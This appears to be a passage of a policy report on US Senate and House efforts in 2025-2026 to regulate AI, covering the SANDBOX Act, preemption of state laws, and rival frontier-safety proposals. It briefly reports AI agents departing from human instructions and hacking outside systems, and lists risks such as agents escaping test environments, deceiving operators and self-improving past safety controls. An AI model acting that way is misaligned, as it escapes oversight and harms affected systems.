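- Harmful uses: action against impersonation scams and AI-generated sexual images of children.
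- Human dignity: more attention to bioethics in federal policy, and opposition to AI-driven eugenics.

The fourth pillar followed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in setting rules against specific abuses by users. Roll Call's list included nothing about testing advanced models for catastrophic risk. The third pillar revived preemption, but Cruz did not say what the federal standard would contain, and that omission had been the moratorium's weakness. At the hearing he attacked Colorado's AI act for treating differences in outcomes between groups as evidence of prejudice, and Kratsios agreed that the act was a good example of why preemption was needed. Blackburn again defended the states, this time for protecting copyright holders.

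### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Cruz introduced a bill for the first pillar, S. 2750, the same day. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs, run a program that suspends or changes federal rules for AI products. The program would cover agencies' regulations and guidance, including regulations that a statute requires, but would not suspend the statutes themselves or preempt state laws.

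Both developers and users of AI could apply if they were under US jurisdiction and had, or would soon set up, a business in the United States. An applicant would have to name each rule it wanted waived, explain the benefits, disclose any criminal convictions among its senior managers, and describe the reasonably foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. The bill lists three kinds of risk: risks to health and safety, unfair or deceptive trade practices, and economic damage. It defines economic damage narrowly, as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. Privacy and discrimination are not on the list, though some privacy violations would count as unfair or deceptive.

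To illustrate the deadlines, suppose a bus company wants to use cameras and an AI system to check its buses' brakes before each trip, but a hypothetical Transportation Department rule requires a mechanic to do it.

1. The company sends OSTP a complete application, which lists brake failure as a foreseeable risk and offers a weekly check by a mechanic.
2. OSTP has 14 days to pass the application to the department.
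3. The department has 90 days to consult outside experts and decide, and may ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it does not object and may go ahead.
4. Here the department refuses on day 134, the last day allowed. The company appeals to OSTP, which has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the department's concerns. If OSTP thinks so, it approves the waiver over the department's refusal.
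5. OSTP then has 45 days to provide a written agreement setting out the safeguards. The waiver starts once the parties have signed, about eight months after the application.

The waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking the agreement. If the brakes failed and hurt passengers, the company would have 72 hours to report it. The passengers could still sue for damages, but the department could not fine the company for skipping the mechanic's inspection as long as it followed the agreement. The program would end after 12 years.

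OSTP's director could also apply to waive any rule himself if he thought this would advance AI, and if the application was refused, he would decide the appeal. Any company could then ask to use the waiver. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, which both houses would consider under expedited procedures. These provisions would allow the sandbox, usually a way to test a product, to also be used to find and remove regulations across the government.

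### Critics and Cruz's reply

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Roll Call that companies with unsafe tools could get "hall passes" from rules written to protect the public. The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter against waivers of up to a decade (*Letter opposing S. 2750*). Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat whose state had just launched its own AI sandbox, doubted that OSTP was the right place for a federal one, "if we need one at all."

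Cruz had anticipated the criticism, saying that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that participants must "follow the same laws as everyone else." He noted that judges were already applying consumer protection, contract and negligence law to AI. The bill supports him on lawsuits and statutes. It also requires participants to warn consumers that a product is a test and to report regularly on any harm. But the program exists to exempt companies from rules that bind their competitors, so his claim about "the same laws" goes too far. The critics' best evidence is the approval process, because an understaffed agency could lose its say by failing to respond in time, and one that objects in time could still be overruled on appeal.

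At the hearing, Cantwell had asked whether an AI czar would be "waving a wand every day saying no and yes." Kratsios answered, "No, no, that sits with the agencies." He may have been describing how he pictured sandboxes under the Action Plan, but under Cruz's bill, Kratsios's own office can make the final decision.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, praised the bill. As chair, Cruz could have put it to a vote, but the American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

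### Preemption returns with federal rules attached

In November 2025, Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, with Trump's public support. They dropped it in early December after members of both parties objected. On December 11, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with those laws could lose some broadband money under the order, a threat Cruz had also used in June. Because an executive order cannot cancel a state law, Trump also told his advisers to propose legislation.

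Blackburn now became a leading author of preemption bills. On March 18, 2026, she released a draft that she presented as a way to write Trump's December order into law, and called for "one federal rulebook for AI," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because she had complained in 2025 that Congress was silencing the states while passing nothing itself, and her draft included protections for children and creators. According to Proskauer's *White House AI framework stakes out national policy position*, the draft also differed from the White House's proposals on liability and preemption, and would have settled by statute the dispute over copyright and AI training, which the White House wanted to leave to the courts.

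On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the most detailed House proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day.

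| Proposal | Length | State laws affected | Federal AI rules in return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten years | AI laws in every state | None |
| Cruz's redraft, June 2025 | Ten years | AI laws in states that took the new broadband money | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Five years | As in Cruz's redraft, with exemptions for laws that did not unduly burden AI | None |
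| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years | Laws on developing AI models | Safety duties for the largest developers, with fines |

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The draft would also preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by today's state laws into a federal ceiling. Safety groups also argued the override would reach further than its wording suggests. They have a point, because development and use are hard to separate. A state rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm is about use, but a company may have to train its model differently to obey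 it.

### The markup that Cruz planned

By June 2026 Cruz was reportedly planning a markup on AI, and the White House and Republicans in Congress were discussing a trade that would package preemption with children's online safety and deepfake bills, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act* reported that Cantwell said "nobody on the committee" knew what Cruz or Blackburn would propose, and that she saw no need to tie children's safety to "bad AI policy." On July 21 Cruz said he intended to hold a markup on Blackburn's bill if she introduced it with narrow preemption language, according to NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association.

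The committee met on August 5 to consider other bills. It approved four on children's online safety by voice vote, including one by Cruz and Brian Schatz that would make AI companies give parents control over their children's chatbot accounts. Cruz's summary of the bills, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, does not mention overriding state AI laws. Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the final countdown* reports that he had already postponed a separate markup of a bipartisan framework for frontier models until after the August recess because senators were still negotiating mandatory testing and government oversight.

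That markup does not appear to have taken place in the autumn either. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican News* (2026) mentions no vote on an AI framework between September 23 and November 19. The committee approved twelve bills on November 18, but Democrats boycotted the session, so it is unlikely to have produced a bipartisan deal on AI. Preemption was still being negotiated, and a Senate draft that emerged in September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

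## Safety legislation returns, 2026

While the talks on preemption continued, Cantwell and Young tried again to write the federal AI testing center, NIST's CAISI, into law. Young led their 2026 bill, S. 3952, and Cantwell cosponsored it. The bill would also direct CAISI to develop voluntary standards for testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

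Like S. 4178, their 2024 bill, the new bill would establish a permanent body at NIST to set voluntary standards. But a Republican now led the effort, which made sense while Republicans controlled the agenda, and the bill would make permanent a center that the Trump administration had named and given its remit. This addressed Cruz's earlier complaint about codifying a Biden creation, but not his complaint that voluntary guidance tends to become compulsory.

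Writing the center into law would have prevented it from being changed again by announcement, but developers could still have declined to cooperate with it. By autumn, Cantwell was asking for much more.

### The talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

Over the summer, AI agents reportedly departed from human instructions and hacked outside systems, and researchers who had left leading companies warned publicly about the technology, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Some prominent industry leaders also called for stronger government oversight, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

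In the Senate, the most promising response was a bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating. Aides told Roll Call that it built on S. 3312, the Thune–Klobuchar bill that the committee had approved in July 2024 (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Cruz could schedule the new bill's markup and Thune, as majority leader, could give it floor time, an advantage that S. 4178 had lacked. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

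The negotiators published no text, so the terms are known only from Senate aides, a lobbyist and others close to the talks. According to Rozen, the bill would have created a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. In negligence law, a duty of care obliges people to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and a court usually decides after an accident whether they did enough. The bill would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The secretary could then have questioned a company's precautions before anyone was hurt.

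The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. A company with a safe model might lose months to its competitors if officials could block the model first and defend the decision later, but if they had to persuade a judge first, a dangerous model might already be in use by the time they won.

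In return, the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. One aide gave the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. These limits on state laws were narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which covered AI laws in general. State laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models would have been the most likely to be blocked, but a state law on children's use of chatbots would probably have remained enforceable.

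Negotiating over such a bill was itself a considerable change for Cruz. In 2024 he had called AI's existential dangers "all theoretical" and opposed a testing institute that had no power over companies. In 2026 he was discussing a binding duty for developers and a government power to stop a product. He still described the problem narrowly, writing on X that he wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." The terms came from other people, so they are better evidence of what was under discussion than of what Cruz would have accepted.

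### Cantwell's objections and the stall

As of mid-September, Cantwell had given the negotiators feedback but was not part of the talks. Roll Call reported that she opposed a light-touch approach and also opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She had already posted her concerns on X, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

Her most specific demand was that "meaningful legislation" require scientists and other experts at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. Her 2024 bill also gave the laboratories a central role, but it let companies choose whether to submit their models. Klobuchar also wanted to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. According to Stan, the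 main fight in the talks was over who would run the safety tests.

Both approaches have drawbacks, which helps explain why this was so contentious. A duty of care requires a company to be careful but doesn't specify how to judge whether it was. If the company runs its own tests, the government mostly sees the evidence the company chose to collect. Mandatory government testing would give officials their own evidence, but they would need enough skilled staff and computing power to keep up with every frontier release.

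Outside groups pressed the negotiators from the same side as Cantwell. On September 16, more than a dozen organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Thune and Schumer. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026), asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The Senate draft, as aides described it, would not have met the last of these requests.

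Republicans were divided too, and some of the most powerful opposed any new regulation. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police." John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, doubted that any solution would get a vote in the weeks available. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pushing their own bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch."

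By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress. He said this frustrated him.

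Cruz had enough Republicans on the committee to approve a bill without Democratic votes, but it would then have needed 60 votes on the Senate floor, including several from Democrats. The calendar made this harder because the House planned to meet for only one week before the election and the Senate for three. Cruz was partly responsible for the shortage of time in September, since he had also called off a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

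### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

On the day the stall became public, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill immediately. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) gives the bill's title as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill did not yet have a number.

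The bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers of frontier models would have had to:

- put safety plans in place;
- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it;
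- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

A company that wanted to release a model on December 1 would have had to give the board access by October 17. The deadline would have given officials a chance to find a problem while the company could still fix it.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without the committee review, debate and amendments its rules normally allow, provided no senator objects. A single objection blocks the request, but the bill can still go through committee and reach the floor. The Senate passed Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent in December 2024.

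This time Cruz objected, saying the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He also said federal standards had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws," and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He objected to the process as well, saying Congress should not write AI laws "hastily or in a closed manner."

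Cruz was already concerned about the Commerce Department in 2024, when he wanted Congress to approve its major AI rules. Now he proposed judges as the check. This also fits the Senate draft, which would have let a company go to court over a blocked model. But companies can usually challenge a federal agency's decisions in court even when a law creates no special procedure. Cruz's phrase leaves open the harder questions of whether a judge would have to approve the government's decision before it took effect and which side would have to prove its case.

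Cruz's objection to haste was reasonable, because passing an unnumbered bill by unanimous consent would have skipped committee scrutiny of a new regulator with power over some of the country's largest companies. His complaint about a "closed manner" is weaker, because his own negotiations with Thune and Klobuchar had produced no public text either. As chair, he could also have held a hearing and a markup on Warner's subject.

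Warner called his request "as pared down as possible" and said he had not spoken to a senator in either party who thought Congress could do nothing. Brian Schatz, who cosponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed to incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks, but also credited some companies with taking steps to address the risks.

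The White House offered a voluntary alternative the same day. After a lunch with technology executives, it released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which Trump and the executives signed. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and included some specific steps to follow. The signers acknowledged that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps." Asked why the public should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

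Hawley disagreed, and in *The Washington Post* that day he argued on national security grounds for mandatory testing before release. Warner's approach therefore had at least some Republican support in principle, though Hawley's article did not endorse Warner's bill. Two days after Cruz's objection, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill.

### Cantwell's framework of October 7

Cantwell published her own plan, a framework of six principles without legislative text, on October 7, less than four weeks before the election. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that the framework could become more than one bill and that Cantwell intended to develop bipartisan legislation.

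The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists principles covering safety standards, testing and audits, disclosure and accountability, partnerships with industry, protections for children and workers, and international cooperation. The first three would make up the new system for frontier models.

NIST would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would have to address cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; and agents that escape developers' secure test environments. Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get closer review. NIST would also write specialized standards for open-source models and update all of its standards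 as AI developed.

Government and independent experts would then test the models continuously. The aide said that testing whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, whereas a private tester might be well placed to check whether agents deceive their operators. An independent auditor would have to confirm that a model met the standards before its developer could release it.

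Developers would also have to publicly disclose potential risks and what they were doing about them, and report safety incidents. Those incidents would include "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. When the committee rewrote S. 4178 in 2024, it removed even guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI caused harm.

Cantwell's announcement presented many of the principles as ideas she had promoted for years. That is true of her work on NIST standards, expert testing and international cooperation. But in 2024 she had asked companies to follow good practices, and now she wanted to keep their models off the market until an auditor approved them. At the May 2025 hearing, Schatz had protested that no Democrat was proposing European-style preapproval. Cantwell's audit requirement comes close to that, although an independent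 auditor would give the approval, using standards from NIST.

| Proposal | Main duties for developers | Who would test the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S. 4178, 2024 | None; voluntary best practices | AISI and national laboratories, if companies volunteered |
| S. 3952, 2026 | None reported; voluntary testing standards | CAISI would write standards for testing |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | A duty to design against catastrophic risks | In dispute |
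| Warner's bill, September 2026 | Binding standards, safety plans and incident reports | The AI Safety Board would get access 45 days before release |
| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Binding standards, disclosure, incident reports and an audit before release | Government and independent experts, continuously |

The framework did not include an enforcement mechanism. The aide said senators would work one out as they turned the principles into a bill, and that it could include civil or criminal penalties depending on the violation. This is a large gap because NIST has little experience of punishing companies that ignore its standards. Congress would have to give it new powers or choose another agency to enforce the rules. The strength of the audit requirement would also depend on who chose and paid the auditors, since a developer that could pick its own might look for a lenient one.

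None of the six principles deals specifically with preemption. Cantwell said in September that she opposed overriding state laws under a weak federal standard, which leaves room for a deal under a strong one. If Republicans insist on preemption, as Cruz did in his objection to Warner, she may be able to offer her support for it in exchange for a stronger standard. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September would probably object, since they wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter rules.

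### The election and the next Congress

Democrats won a Senate majority in the November 3 election and will take over in January 2027. Until then, Cruz remains chair of the Commerce Committee and Thune remains majority leader. S. 3952 and Warner's bill will expire if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress begins.

A deal before then was still possible in early December but looked unlikely. Schatz had urged the Senate to take up AI in the lame-duck session, and Cruz had said that any markup would have to happen during that session. But the Democrats' boycott of the committee's November 18 markup was a poor sign for a bill that needed both parties.

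Cantwell, as the committee's senior Democrat, is expected to return as chair, and Cruz would most likely become ranking member again. Neither role will be official until the parties settle their committee posts and the Senate approves them. A Democrat will also replace Thune as majority leader and control which bills reach the floor.

As chair, Cantwell could turn her framework into a bill, schedule a markup and approve it in committee with Democratic votes alone. She would need Republican support to pass it in the Senate, because most bills need 60 votes and Democrats will be well short of that. Young has worked with her on AI testing twice, and Hawley already supports mandatory tests. The House would also have to agree, and Trump could veto the bill, in which case Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

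Cantwell might also have to share responsibility for AI. A proposal for a Senate select committee on AI has led to a dispute over who should handle the subject. Supporters argue that AI falls under several existing committees. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST, for example, while the Banking Committee handles export controls on chips and the Intelligence Committee follows foreign threats. Opponents argue that a new committee would need time to hire staff and could start new disputes over jurisdiction just as the existing committees were ready to write bills.

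An AI committee's effect on Cantwell would depend on the powers the Senate gave it. If it could approve bills and send them to the floor, as the Select Committee on Intelligence can, it could take frontier safety bills away from the Commerce Committee. If it could only hold hearings and make recommendations, like the Special Committee on Aging, Cantwell would remain in charge of writing those bills.
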